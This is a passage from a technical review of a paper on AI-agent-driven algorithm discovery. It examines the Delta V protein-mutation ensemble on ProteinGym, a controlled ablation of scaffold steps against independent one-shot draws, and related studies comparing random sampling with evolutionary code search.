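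Vorontsov and colleagues found that features besides the TF's own preference can matter a great deal. When tested on genomic data, motifs learned from synthetic DNA, which has no neighbouring TFs or genes, had a median AUROC 0.1 to 0.2 lower than motifs learned from genomic data, depending on the program. This gap is several times DALE's lead over STREME, though part of it may reflect the limits of the synthetic experiments.

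Their choice of controls would also help to separate the two explanations. In their main ChIP-seq test, the controls were DNA sequences close to each peak, which are likely to resemble it in general composition. In a separate test of combined motifs, they also used the peaks of unrelated TFs, matched to the bound sequences for GC content. A motif that only describes regions where TFs tend to bind would do badly at distinguishing the bound sequences from those peaks.

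### Other programs and other data

All the benchmark data come from one cell line, with about 200 sequences per TF. In Bailey's tests, STREME did better than MEME on full datasets with thousands of sequences, so these smaller datasets don't show STREME at its best. We don't know how DALE compares with the two tools on larger datasets or in other cell types.

The comparison also covers only two of the many programs available. It leaves out HOMER, which is still widely used and which Smith describes in the first version. DALE hasn't been compared with Dimont or ChIPMunk either, although both did well on ChIP-seq data in the benchmark by Vorontsov and colleagues. That benchmark also shows how much a ranking can depend on the scoring rule. Dimont led when the score added up all the possible sites in a sequence, but lost its advantage when only the best site counted.

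Smith didn't test any neural networks, but this omission matters less. ExplaiNN, the neural method in Vorontsov and colleagues' comparison, performed worse than the older programs when trained on genomic regions, possibly because it had too little data. It would probably do no better with 200 sequences.

Nobody besides Smith appears to have published a test of DALE. Techno-Science repeated the accuracy and speed figures without an independent check. A more demanding test wouldn't be hard to run, because DALE's code is public and Vorontsov and colleagues have released their scoring programs and their data, already split into training and test sets.

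## Delta V: combining five protein models

Delta V, the protein algorithm in the first version of the paper, combines the predictions of five existing protein models into a single score for each mutation. The search for Delta V ran for eight days and used 475 million tokens, about twice as many as the search for DALE. It cost about $318 at public prices.

### Measuring mutations, and predicting them

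Biologists use deep mutational scanning to measure the effects of many mutations at once. They make thousands of versions of a gene, each coding for a protein with one or more changed amino acids, and put them into cells. Then they apply a test that favours cells with a working protein, such as growth in an antibiotic that the protein breaks down. They sequence the genes before and after the test, and score each mutant by how much more or less common it became.

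An experiment like this covers only a small part of the possible mutants. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 single mutants and about 16 million double mutants, so biologists would like to predict the effects of mutations instead of measuring them all.

ProteinGym, the benchmark for such predictions, began as part of *Tranception* (2022), a paper that introduced a prediction model. The experiments in that first collection measured properties such as heat stability, binding, drug resistance and viral replication. Notin, Kollasch and colleagues later presented a larger version in *ProteinGym*. Its 217 experiments, called assays, measured about 2.5 million mutants of 187 proteins, according to *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

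ProteinGym has a supervised track, where programs may learn from some of the measurements, and a zero-shot track, where the measurements serve only to grade the predictions. Delta V competes in the zero-shot track.

The main measure is Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the predicted order of the mutants matches the measured order, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented assay with five mutants:

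| Mutant | Measured rank | Predicted score | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 | 4.0 | 1 |
| M2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| M3 | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| M4 | 5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| M5 | 4 | −3.0 | 5 |

If no ranks are tied, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a mutant's two ranks and $n$ is the number of mutants. Four mutants are off by one place, so $\rho$ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

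As *Exploring zero-shot structure-based protein fitness prediction* (2025) explains, ProteinGym calculates its official score by averaging first the assays on the same protein, then the proteins within each type of function, and finally the five functions (activity, binding, expression, organismal fitness and stability). Each function therefore counts for a fifth of the total, however many assays it has. Delta V's official score is 0.551, while a simple average over all 217 assays gives 0.569. Comparisons with other programs have to use the official figure.

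### The five models

Delta V starts from published predictions, so it doesn't run the five models itself. The scores below come from Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-and-Reason*, except that they list only a smaller version of ESM2:

| Model | Information it uses | ProteinGym score |
|---|---|---|
| VenusREM | Sequence, structure and related proteins | 0.518 |
| ProSST-2048 | Sequence and structure | 0.507 |
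| S3F-MSA | Sequence, structure and related proteins | 0.496 |
| GEMME | Related proteins | 0.455 |
| ESM2-15B | Sequence | 0.414 for the version with 650 million parameters |

ESM2 is a protein language model. It learns from a large collection of natural proteins to predict which amino acid belongs at each position, much as a text model learns to fill in a missing word. A mutation gets a low score if it replaces a likely amino acid with an unlikely one. ProSST works similarly but also uses the protein's three-dimensional shape, which this version encodes using 2,048 types of local structure.

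GEMME relies on evolution. It starts from an alignment, which lines up the sequences of related proteins from different species. If nearly all the sequences have the same amino acid at a position, a change there is probably harmful.

VenusREM combines the two kinds of evidence. For every position, it mixes ProSST's scores for the 20 amino acids with their frequencies in the alignment:

$$F = (1-\alpha)R + \alpha E$$

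$R$ is the score from ProSST, $E$ is the score from the alignment, and VenusREM sets $\alpha$ to 0.8. The score of a mutation is the difference in $F$ between the new amino acid and the original one.

Suppose ProSST gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.6 and the new one 0.01. The difference in $R$ is ln(0.01/0.6), or −4.1. In the alignment, the original has a frequency of 0.70 and the new one 0.02. The difference in $E$, as Tan, Tian and colleagues define it, is 0.02 − 0.70 = −0.68. The mutation scores 0.2 × (−4.1) + 0.8 × (−0.68) = −1.36. The alignment has four times the weight, but it contributes less than ProSST because its scores vary over a much smaller range.

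VenusREM already contains ProSST, so Delta V uses ProSST's predictions twice, once directly and once through VenusREM. The five models are therefore not fully independent.

This matters because averaging works best when models make different errors. If $n$ models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have errors with correlation $r$, the error of their average has variance

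$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Averaging five models removes only 16% of the variance when their correlation is 0.8, but 48% when it is 0.4. A weak model can therefore help a strong one if it is wrong about different mutations. In a test by Tan, Tian and colleagues on 21 assays, ProSST scored 0.557 and the alignment alone scored 0.409, but a mixture of the two reached 0.577.

### How Delta V combines them

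Smith describes Delta V as a pipeline of seven stages. One of them sets the influence of each model by the formula

$$w = \text{base} \times (1 + \alpha c)$$

Each model has a fixed base weight. The term $c$ adjusts that weight for each case, and $\alpha$ determines how strongly the weight responds to $c$. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in VenusREM.

Here is the calculation for one mutation. All the numbers are invented, and the predictions are already on a common scale, with negative values for harmful mutations:

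| Model | Prediction | Base weight | αc | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VenusREM | −1.2 | 0.30 | +0.2 | 0.36 |
| S3F-MSA | −0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| ProSST-2048 | −1.0 | 0.20 | +0.1 | 0.22 |
| GEMME | −0.4 | 0.20 | −0.3 | 0.14 |
| ESM2-15B | +0.3 | 0.10 | −0.5 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is −0.77 with the base weights. It falls to −0.88 with the adjusted weights because the models that predict the most harm get a larger share of the total weight. The average changes only if the adjustment differs between models. If $\alpha c$ were +0.2 for all five, every weight would grow by a fifth and the average would stay at −0.77.

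Delta V also passes residuals to neighbouring positions. A residual is a score minus its expected value. The finished program has no measurements, so the residual here can only be a gap between predictions, rather than between a prediction and a measurement as in many statistical methods. For example, if the mutations at position 50 look worse than expected by 0.5 and the program passes on a tenth of that, the scores at positions 49 and 51 fall by 0.05.

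Some benefit would make biological sense, because positions close together often have similar surroundings, and mutations in a protein's buried core tend to do more damage than mutations on its surface. But the assumption can fail where successive amino acids point alternately inward and outward. A buried position's bad score would then worsen the score of an exposed neighbour that tolerates change well.

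### A last stage that cannot change the ranking

In the last stage, Delta V transforms every score $x$ into

$$\operatorname{sign}(x)\,|x|^{0.7}$$

This transformation compresses large values, although Smith writes that it expands them. For example, 4 becomes 2.6. Only values between −1 and 1 move away from zero, as when 0.1 becomes 0.2.

Either way, the order of the scores stays the same, because a larger $x$ always gives a larger result. The predictions in the five-mutant example (4.0, 1.5, 0.1, −0.5 and −3.0) become 2.64, 1.33, 0.20, −0.62 and −2.16. Their ranks haven't changed, so the Spearman correlation is still 0.8.

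The transformation also has little effect on ProteinGym's other four measures. AUC (also called AUROC) depends only on the order of the predictions. NDCG, which is higher when the best mutants are placed near the top, and top recall, the share of the best mutants that a program finds, also use the predictions only to rank the mutants. The Matthews correlation coefficient requires dividing the predictions into two classes, but it doesn't change either if the cutoff is set by rank, for example at the median.

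The stage would matter to someone who read the scores as effect sizes or averaged them with another model's, but it has no effect on the benchmark score. The search therefore can't have kept it for improving that score, and it probably entered the program along with another change that did. DALE's Pareto ranking is a similar leftover. When a language model writes the code and a script judges only the total score, nobody removes the parts that have no effect, and the explanation attached to such a part can be wrong without affecting the score.

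### The result

In the first version, Delta V leads on all five measures, with a Spearman score of 0.551 compared with 0.518 for VenusREM. Smith reports that Delta V ties on Spearman with VenusRAR, which Tan, Yu and colleagues presented in February 2026, six months before Smith's paper.

A lead of 0.033 is substantial for this benchmark, where VenusREM is only 0.011 ahead of ProSST-2048. Smith writes in the first version that the confidence intervals in the comparison don't overlap, but both include the range from 0.549 to 0.557. The overlap doesn't refute the lead, because the programs were graded on the same assays. Some assays are much harder than others for every program, which widens both intervals without making the difference between the programs any less certain. A paired comparison, like the one Smith used for DALE and STREME, would be a better test.

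The table of rivals also has errors. It misplaces VenusRAR's scores for expression (0.558) and organismal fitness (0.505), and it omits AIDO-Protein-RAG, which tied with VenusREM at 0.518. The omission doesn't affect the overall lead, but AIDO-Protein-RAG is stronger than VenusREM on some functions. It scores 0.491 on organismal fitness, compared with 0.459 for VenusREM, so comparing Delta V with VenusREM alone overstates Delta V's improvement over the best earlier result on that function.

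### The investigator supplied the predictions

The largest gain in the search came from Smith, who gave the agents the predictions of the five models. The score then rose from 0.445 to 0.578.

These figures are probably not on the official scale. A search that keeps only improvements should not end below a score it has already reached, but the finished program scores 0.551 by the official method and 0.569 as a simple average, both below 0.578. The search may have used only some of the assays or averaged the scores differently.

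Whatever the scale, the jump required very little from the agents. A program that returned VenusREM's predictions unchanged would get an official score of 0.518. The agents contributed only what Delta V gained beyond the models it was given. Smith made the most important decision, to stop asking the agents for a new prediction method and have them combine the best existing ones.

That decision was sensible, because general-purpose language models are poor at predicting the effects of particular mutations. When Tan, Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-Reasoner to predict these effects directly, it scored 0.159, far below the weakest protein model in their comparison. Their system also leaves the prediction to specialised models and uses the language model to set the weight of each.

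### How much a plain average would have achieved

Smith doesn't report the score of a plain average of the five models, so we can't tell how much the weights, the residuals and the other stages added over simple averaging.

Tan, Yu and colleagues provide the nearest substitute. VenusRAR combines six models, three of which (VenusREM, ProSST-2048 and GEMME) are also in Delta V. Their plain average scores 0.542 without any search or tuning. That is 0.024 above VenusREM, or almost three quarters of Delta V's lead over it.

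VenusRAR then has a language model set the weights. For each protein, the model receives descriptions of the six predictors, along with information such as the alignment's size and the predicted structure's reliability. It can reduce the influence of structure-based predictors where the structure is doubtful. Setting the weights this way raises the score from 0.542 to 0.551. But the choice of language model made little difference, and with other models the score was as low as 0.543. Tan, Yu and colleagues conclude that this part of their system relies on adjusting weights rather than on reasoning, and that small language models suffice.

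The choice of models to average also matters. Tan, Tian and colleagues averaged six versions of ProSST, and their reported gain implies a score of about 0.525 before they added their corrections. The average of six different kinds of model scored 0.017 higher, as one would expect if versions of one model share many errors.

| Method | What it combines | ProteinGym score |
|---|---|---|
| VenusREM | ProSST and an alignment | 0.518 |
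| Plain average | Six versions of ProSST | about 0.525 |
| Plain average | The six models in VenusRAR | 0.542 |
| VenusRAR | The same six, weighted by a language model | 0.551 |
| Delta V | Five models and seven stages | 0.551 |

A plain average of Delta V's five models could be better or worse than 0.542. ESM2 is weak on its own, and ProSST is counted twice, but S3F-MSA is stronger than some of the models that VenusRAR uses in its place. If the average were around 0.54, the work that used 475 million tokens would have improved on it by about 0.01. Calculating the average needs only the published predictions, so it would have been far easier than anything else in the project.

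Delta V does have a practical advantage over VenusRAR. It is an ordinary Python function, so anyone can inspect the rule, and it needs no language model once the search is over. For a new protein, a user would still have to run all five models first, including one with 15 billion parameters.

The overall correlation also doesn't measure whether the best mutants are at the top of the list. A program can rank the whole set well and still fail at this, which matters to protein engineers because they usually have the budget to make only a few dozen mutants. In a test by Tan, Yu and colleagues on 31 assays with nearly complete data, a further check of the candidates by language models raised the share of the five best mutants found by up to 367% compared with the plain average. They then made 30 mutants of Cas12i3, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and 14 were more active than the original.

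### Is Delta V zero-shot?

The finished program fits the usual definition. It calculates its scores from the models' predictions and uses no experimental measurements.

The search that produced Delta V did use the experimental scores. After each evaluation, the agents received nine kinds of diagnostic calculated from these scores, and the validation script kept the changes that raised the correlation with them. Smith held out no assays, so the search used the same 217 that supplied the final result.

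Information from the measurements can reach the program even if none of them appear in its code. For instance, the diagnostics showed that the predictions were worse for double mutants than for single ones. An agent that reads this can try several corrections that refer only to the predictions, and the script will keep the one that best fits the measurements. This is closer to supervised learning, and ProteinGym's supervised track requires a program to make its predictions on data that it did not learn from.

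The effect is probably small compared with the lead over VenusREM, because the program is a fairly simple rule, the benchmark has 217 assays, and the plain average of VenusRAR's models achieves most of such a lead without tuning. The smaller differences are less certain. If luck added only 0.0003 to each of the 29 changes that the script accepted from the Scientist agent, the total would be almost 0.009, as much as VenusRAR gained from its language model.

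The official average adds to the risk because it gives every function the same weight. If a function has assays on only ten proteins, a rule that happens to raise the correlation for one of them by 0.1 raises the final score by 0.002, though it may not help with any other protein.

Few programs on the benchmark are entirely free of this problem. VenusREM's setting of 0.8 also came from validation data, according to Tan, Tian and colleagues. But that setting is one number, whereas Smith's agents could change any part of the program after every evaluation for eight days.

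A fair test would use measurements that played no part in the search. Smith could have set aside 40 or 50 of the assays at the start and tested the finished program on those. Another option is a separate benchmark such as *VenusMutHub* (2025), which uses small-scale laboratory measurements that are much harder to predict. VenusREM's correlation there is 0.23, less than half of its ProteinGym score. ProSST-2048 is well ahead of GEMME on ProteinGym, but they are almost level on VenusMutHub, at 0.208 and 0.206. Weights that suit ProteinGym may therefore not be best elsewhere.

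Tan, Tian and colleagues ran such a test on a set of corrections that can be added to any protein model, including a formula that sets VenusREM's $\alpha$ separately for each protein. They compared versions of the corrections on 21 ProteinGym assays, then tried them on VenusMutHub and on a new collection of 89 assays of viral proteins, after removing any measurements that the new collection shared with the other two. The corrections raised the correlation for all 71 combinations of model and scoring method on all three benchmarks, by an average of 0.068 on ProteinGym, 0.056 on VenusMutHub and 0.094 on the viral proteins. Delta V has no comparable evidence that its gain carries over to other data.

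### The leaderboard since August

The first version links to a request to add Delta V to the ProteinGym benchmark (pull request 117 in ProteinGym's code repository). It is unclear whether the maintainers accepted it. In September 2026, Tan, Tian and colleagues still gave 0.518 as the best official score, so neither Delta V nor VenusRAR was on the leaderboard they used.

By then, Delta V no longer had the highest published score either. Tan, Tian and colleagues applied their corrections to six versions of ProSST and averaged the results. The combined system, VenusREM2, scores 0.556, which is 0.005 higher than Delta V and VenusRAR. The difference is small, but VenusREM2 uses a single family of models, and its corrections had passed tests on outside data.

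Smith does not explain why the second version leaves out Delta V. The code availability statement in that version still lists a public repository with the Delta V program, its evaluation code and the full search history, so other researchers could calculate the missing plain average or test each stage separately. Smith also still praises DALE as evidence that the system can do more than "optimize combinations of existing tools", a phrase that fairly describes what the system did in Delta V.

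## The controlled test of the scientific-method steps

For the second version of the paper, Smith ran the controlled test that the first version lacked. The agent started from the same baseline program many times, each time with different parts of the scaffold missing.

Smith calls each condition an arm, as in a medical trial. There are ten arms with ten runs each, and each run lasts 15 counted iterations. Every arm uses the same language model and the same task, finding DNA motifs. The agents try to raise a training score calculated on 15 transcription factors (TFs).

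| Arm | What the agent works with |
|---|---|
| B | The full scaffold, with all the scientific-method steps |
| C | The full scaffold, but one overall score instead of results for each TF |
| D | The scaffold without predictions or notes on obstacles |
| E | The scaffold without the lab notebook, causal_model.md |
| F | The scaffold without the reconciliation of prediction and result |
| I | The full scaffold with an enforced worksheet format |
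| G | No scaffold: the agent writes a program, tests it and tries again |
| J | The same as G, plus files that record the state of the search |
| K | The same as G, but with only an overall score |
| L | The floor prompt: the problem, the evaluation interface, the baseline and the agent's last attempt |

The agents in arm B followed the scaffold's instructions. Smith concludes that the model can follow an elaborate procedure faithfully. Skipped steps, which had led Smith to enforce the procedure, are therefore unlikely to explain arm B's results.

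### What fifteen fresh attempts achieve

Comparing the arms can show whether a step helps the loop, but not whether the loop is worth running. The agent writes 15 programs in 15 iterations, and the loop keeps the best one. Even if the agent learned nothing from earlier iterations, the best of 15 programs would usually be much better than the average one.

Smith therefore also had the same model write programs in one-shot draws, which are single attempts with no memory of earlier ones. The paper calls a series of these draws a bandit, after the slot machine, where one pull doesn't influence the next. Some draws used a corrected version of the full-scaffold prompt, and others used the no-scaffold prompt. The draws form two pools, one of 114 and one of 88.

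A pool like this is enough to estimate the expected best result from any smaller number of draws. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) analyses this calculation for a similar problem, the tuning of language-processing models. Researchers often report only their best result, without saying how many attempts it took.

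Sort the $m$ scores in the pool from the lowest, $x_1$, to the highest, $x_m$. A draw picked at random scores no more than $x_i$ with probability $i/m$. All of $n$ draws score no more than $x_i$ with probability $(i/m)^n$, so the expected best of $n$ draws is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{m}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{m}\right)^n\right]$$

In an invented pool of four programs that score 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the average score is 0.65. If two programs are drawn at random with replacement, the probabilities that the higher score is each of these values are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the higher score averages 0.71. A second attempt therefore raises the average by 0.06, even though it uses nothing from the first.

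In Smith's test, the expected best score from 15 independent attempts, each made with no memory of the others, is 0.846. A loop of 15 iterations is worth using only if it scores higher than that.

### The scores

| Condition | Mean training score | Difference from 15 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Floor prompt (L) | 0.890 | +0.044 |
| No scaffold (G) | 0.846 | 0 |
| No scaffold, overall score only (K) | about 0.808 | −0.038 |
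| Full scaffold (B) | 0.794 | −0.052 |

Seven of the ten arms did no better than samples from the no-scaffold prompt. The full scaffold did worse than those samples, and arm G matched them. The floor prompt, which gave the agent no framework and showed it only its last attempt, did best.

In the abstract of the second version, Smith describes the draws as coming from "the same model and prompt" as the loops. For most arms, only the model is the same. The pools of draws cover two prompts, and the other eight arms each use a different prompt, so a gap between one of those arms and the draws could come from the prompt as well as the loop.

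Arm G is the clearest case, because the loop and the draws share a prompt. Its agents could build on earlier programs and see how they had scored, yet they ended where 15 independent attempts would have ended. One possible reason is that attempts within a loop are too much alike. If $n$ scores come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the expected best of 15 is about

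$$\mu + 1.74\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The best attempt scores 1.74 standard deviations above the mean if the attempts are independent, but only 1.23 above if their correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, the agent has to raise its average score by about half a standard deviation to make up for the lost variety. Smith gave a similar reason for withholding the log from the Kuhn agent.

### How small a difference the test could find

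Two runs of the same arm can end at quite different scores, and each arm had only ten runs. Smith gives a minimum detectable gap of 0.063 between two arms, which is the smallest true difference that a test of this size would usually find (by convention, at least 80% of the time).

The full scaffold scored 0.052 lower than no scaffold. The test could reliably detect harm from a single step only if that step lowered the score by more than this. Arms D, E and F each remove one element, but their results are too imprecise to show whether the predictions, the notebook or the reconciliation caused the lower score.

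The detectable gap of 0.063 also gives a rough margin of error. If Smith used the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, the standard error of a difference between two arms is about 0.063/2.8, or 0.0225, so the 95% margin of error is about ±0.044.

| Comparison | Difference | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Floor prompt over full scaffold | 0.096 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| No scaffold over full scaffold | 0.052 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
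| Floor prompt over no scaffold | 0.044 | 0 to 0.09 |
| No scaffold with detailed results over overall score only | 0.038 | −0.01 to 0.08 |

Only the first of these results is secure. The interval for the second barely excludes zero, and the result would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons possible among ten arms.

Any of the seven arms that fails to beat the draws may be worse than the draws, equal to them or slightly better. The mean of ten runs is uncertain by about 0.03, so an arm with a true lead of 0.02 could easily fail.

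The figure of 0.846 is also an estimate, and Smith's reference bands around it ignore the finite size of the pools. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, identify two problems with such estimates. The first is that the formula allows the same draw to be picked twice, which biases the expected best downward. In the pool of four programs, the best of two different draws averages 0.73, but the formula gives 0.71.

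This hardly matters at the size of Smith's pools. In a pool of 88, the chance that 15 picks include the highest-scoring program is 15.8% if picks can repeat and 17.0% if they can't. Dodge and colleagues found that the competing formulas gave very similar results with a pool of 100. They recommend the slightly biased formula because it varies less and led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. Any correction would raise the expected best of the draws and so make the loops look slightly worse.

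The second problem is that the pool is itself a sample. Eighty-eight draws make fewer than six separate batches of 15, and 114 make fewer than eight. Reusing draws in overlapping batches helps somewhat, but the estimate still rests on about as little evidence as the mean of an arm. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with pools of 50, nominal 95% intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Smith's pools are larger and the batches are smaller, so the error should be less serious, but the bands are probably still too narrow.

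If the estimate of 0.846 has a standard error of about 0.02, the full scaffold's deficit of 0.052 is about twice its combined error. The scaffold probably did worse than fresh draws in this test, though a tie is possible.

### Why the floor prompt came first

The 95% interval for the floor prompt's mean runs from 0.846 to 0.938, so its lower end matches the expected best of 15 draws. Choosing the highest of ten arms also favours arms that scored well by chance. If all ten had the same true score, the highest observed mean would still be about 0.02 above the average.

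If the lead is real, it could come from the loop, since an agent that sees only its last attempt can improve on it without a long record that draws it back to old ideas. It could also come from the prompt, since a short, plain statement of the problem might lead the model to write better programs on the first try. In that case, 15 fresh draws from the floor prompt might also reach 0.890.

The test can't tell these explanations apart, because Smith never drew a pool from the floor prompt. Arm G shows why such a pool is needed, since its loop compares well with the full scaffold and only the draws from its own prompt show that the loop added nothing.

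Fresh draws used about one million tokens each, so the missing pool of 100 draws from the floor prompt would take about 100 million, less than one run of the full scaffold. Those draws would show whether any loop in the test clearly improved on the prompt it used.

### The cost in tokens

A run of the full scaffold scored lower than 15 fresh draws and used 7.4 times as many tokens (111 million compared with about 15 million).

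Most of the tokens went on rereading, because the model has to process the whole conversation again after each tool use. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or about one million, tokens in 20 steps and 7.4 million in 54 steps. These step counts are invented, but the result matches the costs in the test, with 2.7 times as many steps using seven times as many tokens. An agent that has to write a plan, save a prediction, fill in a worksheet and update a notebook takes many more steps than one that only writes and tests a program.

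Computers can store text that a model has already processed, so rereading it takes less computation. Smith estimates that these cached rereads amount to about 2.5 times the counted tokens, so totals depend heavily on whether the rereads are included. At the average price of the searches in the first version, 111 million tokens would cost about $74 and 15 million about $10. The actual difference in cost is probably smaller, since providers usually charge less for cached text.

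The result undermines the first version's claim that the agent needs far fewer attempts than an evolutionary search. The full scaffold did not beat independent draws, with the same number of attempts and far more tokens per attempt. Independent draws are a weaker baseline than an evolutionary search, because no draw builds on earlier ones.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the small differences between arms. If the full scaffold had merely tied with the draws, it would still have been the more expensive way to get the same score. The comparison is also generous to the scaffold, because it matches the number of attempts instead of the tokens. For 111 million tokens, Smith could have made about 111 draws, and the best of 111 should be better than the best of 15. (The pools are too small to say by how much.)

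### Detailed feedback or a single score

In the first version, Smith made an even stronger claim about feedback, calling detailed results for each TF essential and writing that with only an overall score "the search degenerates into blind optimization". The main evidence was Phase 1 of the DALE search, which stalled.

Two direct comparisons test whether the agents benefit from seeing detailed results. In arm C, the agents had the full scaffold but saw only an overall score, and they did about as well as those in arm B. From this, Smith concludes in the second version that an overall score and the best program so far are enough to guide the agent, and that the detailed results added nothing. Without the scaffold, though, the loss of detail seems to have hurt performance, as arm K scored about 0.038 less than arm G.

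Perhaps detailed results help only when the agent has little else to read. A scaffolded agent already has a log, a notebook and a worksheet, and may overlook a table of results among them. In the DALE search, the log also recorded details for each TF, so if Smith left those entries in place for arm C, the agents could still have found the information there.

But the two comparisons may not disagree. Each has a margin of 0.044, so detailed results could have the same effect, 0.02, in both, with chance lowering one estimate and raising the other. The observed difference between the two effects is 0.038, well within its margin of about 0.06.

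Another problem with arm G is that Smith's descriptions of it conflict. In the main text of the second version, G's agents receive detailed results, which makes K a useful comparison. But an appendix describes G as "generate-and-test with scalar feedback", meaning feedback as a single number. If the appendix is right, G and K gave their agents the same kind of feedback, and the 0.038 difference between them is probably chance, which would show how much the results of two nearly identical arms can vary.

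On either reading, the test doesn't support the word "essential". If the main text is right, detailed results may have improved the unscaffolded loop, but only to the level of fresh draws, which use no feedback from earlier attempts. Techno-Science had explained the system's advantage much as the first version did, saying that the agent uses detailed results to form its next hypothesis "rather than starting over at random". In the controlled test, starting over each time worked as well as arm G and better than the full scaffold.

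This doesn't rule out the first version's other criticism of Phase 1, that the agent had been working towards the wrong goal. Every arm in the controlled test used real DNA and a working evaluator. The DALE search may therefore have recovered because it had a good benchmark, regardless of how much the agent could see of the individual results.

### The preregistration

Preregistration is meant to stop a researcher from choosing the analysis that gives the most pleasing answer, but Smith made twelve amendments to the registered plan. An amendment does little harm if the researcher makes it before seeing the results it affects. If it comes later, the researcher can again choose an analysis for its answer, even if the change is disclosed.

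Bias in the analysis is unlikely to have made the full scaffold look worse than it was. Researchers who bias an analysis, knowingly or not, usually favour the answer they expect. Smith had just published a paper that credited the scientific-method steps with the system's success, and the result contradicted the expectation in the registration.

The floor prompt's lead is less well protected against chance, because a difference like this can stand out by luck when there are ten arms to compare. It should be tested again with new runs.

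Arm I, which enforced the worksheet, was exploratory, and Smith disclosed it only afterwards. It still counts towards the ten arms in the headline result. However arm I turned out, at least six of the other nine failed to beat the draws, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on it. Smith also deleted some runs after finding they were contaminated.

### One model, one task and fifteen iterations

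All ten arms used the same language model. A stronger model might make better use of a prediction or a notebook, or it might need them even less. The agents also predicted their own results poorly, and a model that predicted well could benefit more from the same steps.

The task may matter even more. The model almost certainly knew the standard methods of motif finding, so a fresh attempt could start from a good one, which left less for careful experiments to discover. On a problem with no known method, most fresh attempts might fail, and knowing why they failed would be more useful. Smith concludes in the abstract that agents "do not reason their way past what training placed in the weights", but a test with one model and one familiar problem can't establish such a general claim about language models.

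The test is also limited by its small number of iterations. Smith concludes that the model in arm B cannot turn deliberation into an advantage "at this budget", and the qualification is fair. Each search in the test evaluated 15 programs, while the productive phase of the DALE search evaluated about 64. Smith dates the first improvement in that phase to run 25. If this number counts evaluated programs, as the number of the best run probably does, a search of 15 would have ended before DALE's first gain.

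Memory should also help more in a long search, because there is more to remember. The notebook in the DALE search held ten entries, so in a 15-iteration run it would have been full for only the last third. Scaffolded agents might catch up with more time.

But fresh draws also improve with a larger budget. If the scores are roughly normal, the expected best rises from 1.7 standard deviations above the mean with 15 draws to about 2.3 with 64. The scaffold would have to gain more than that to catch up, and there is little reason to expect it to, since its predictions did not become more accurate. A longer test of only arms B, G and L, each with draws from its own prompt, would be a better use of tokens than another ten arms of 15 iterations.

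## What other studies say about sampling, iteration and scientific reasoning in AI agents

In the second version of the paper, Smith generalizes from one experiment, concluding that language-model agents do not reason past what training put in their weights and that automated research consists of sampling, selection and remixing. This conclusion combines three claims that could be true or false separately: that a loop of experiments does no better than fresh attempts, that agents fail to revise their beliefs when the evidence changes, and that models cannot produce anything beyond their training. Independent studies from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on all three and only partly support the conclusion.

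### Random sampling against evolutionary search

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran a test much like Smith's comparison with one-shot draws. They compared evolutionary systems with two simpler methods. In random sampling, a model answers the same prompt many times and the best program wins. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran without errors, and writes another batch. Neither method uses scores to decide which programs to build on. Within each domain, every method had the same budget:

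| Domain | Budget | Evolutionary system | Random sampling at least as good | Sequential sampling at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimization puzzles | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On the mathematical problems, random sampling won two, tied two and lost five, so it was competitive but did worse overall. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so luck could have affected the results. Poor settings are a less likely explanation, because Robert Lange, who presented ShinkaEvolve, helped with its runs.

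Random sampling did badly in the machine-learning competitions, where a good entry has many parts that must work together. Sequential sampling made up most of the shortfall. It is a very light form of iteration, with no hypotheses, predictions or worksheets.

The setup often mattered more than the search method. On one mathematical problem, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. On another problem, ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. A similar effect may explain the lead of Smith's floor prompt.

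Two methods given the same number of attempts can still use different numbers of tokens, because an evolutionary system shows the model its current program and part of its archive, while a fresh attempt needs only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues measured the difference in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026). They used 600 logged runs of 200 programs each, with 40 runs for each pairing of three evolutionary systems and five tasks. An evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with about 4,000 to 6,000 for a fresh attempt.

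At equal token cost, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings, and sampling led slightly in one. In the other three, evolution led by 23 to 28%. Those were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On that problem, edits to a good solution keep improving it for a long time. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good as an edit.

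These margins probably understate evolution's advantage, because the comparison ended when the pool of fresh attempts ran out. At that point, sampling had nearly levelled off but evolution was still improving. The margin also depended on the model. On a task about planning data transfers, evolution led by at most 5% with GPT-5 mini and by 53 to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

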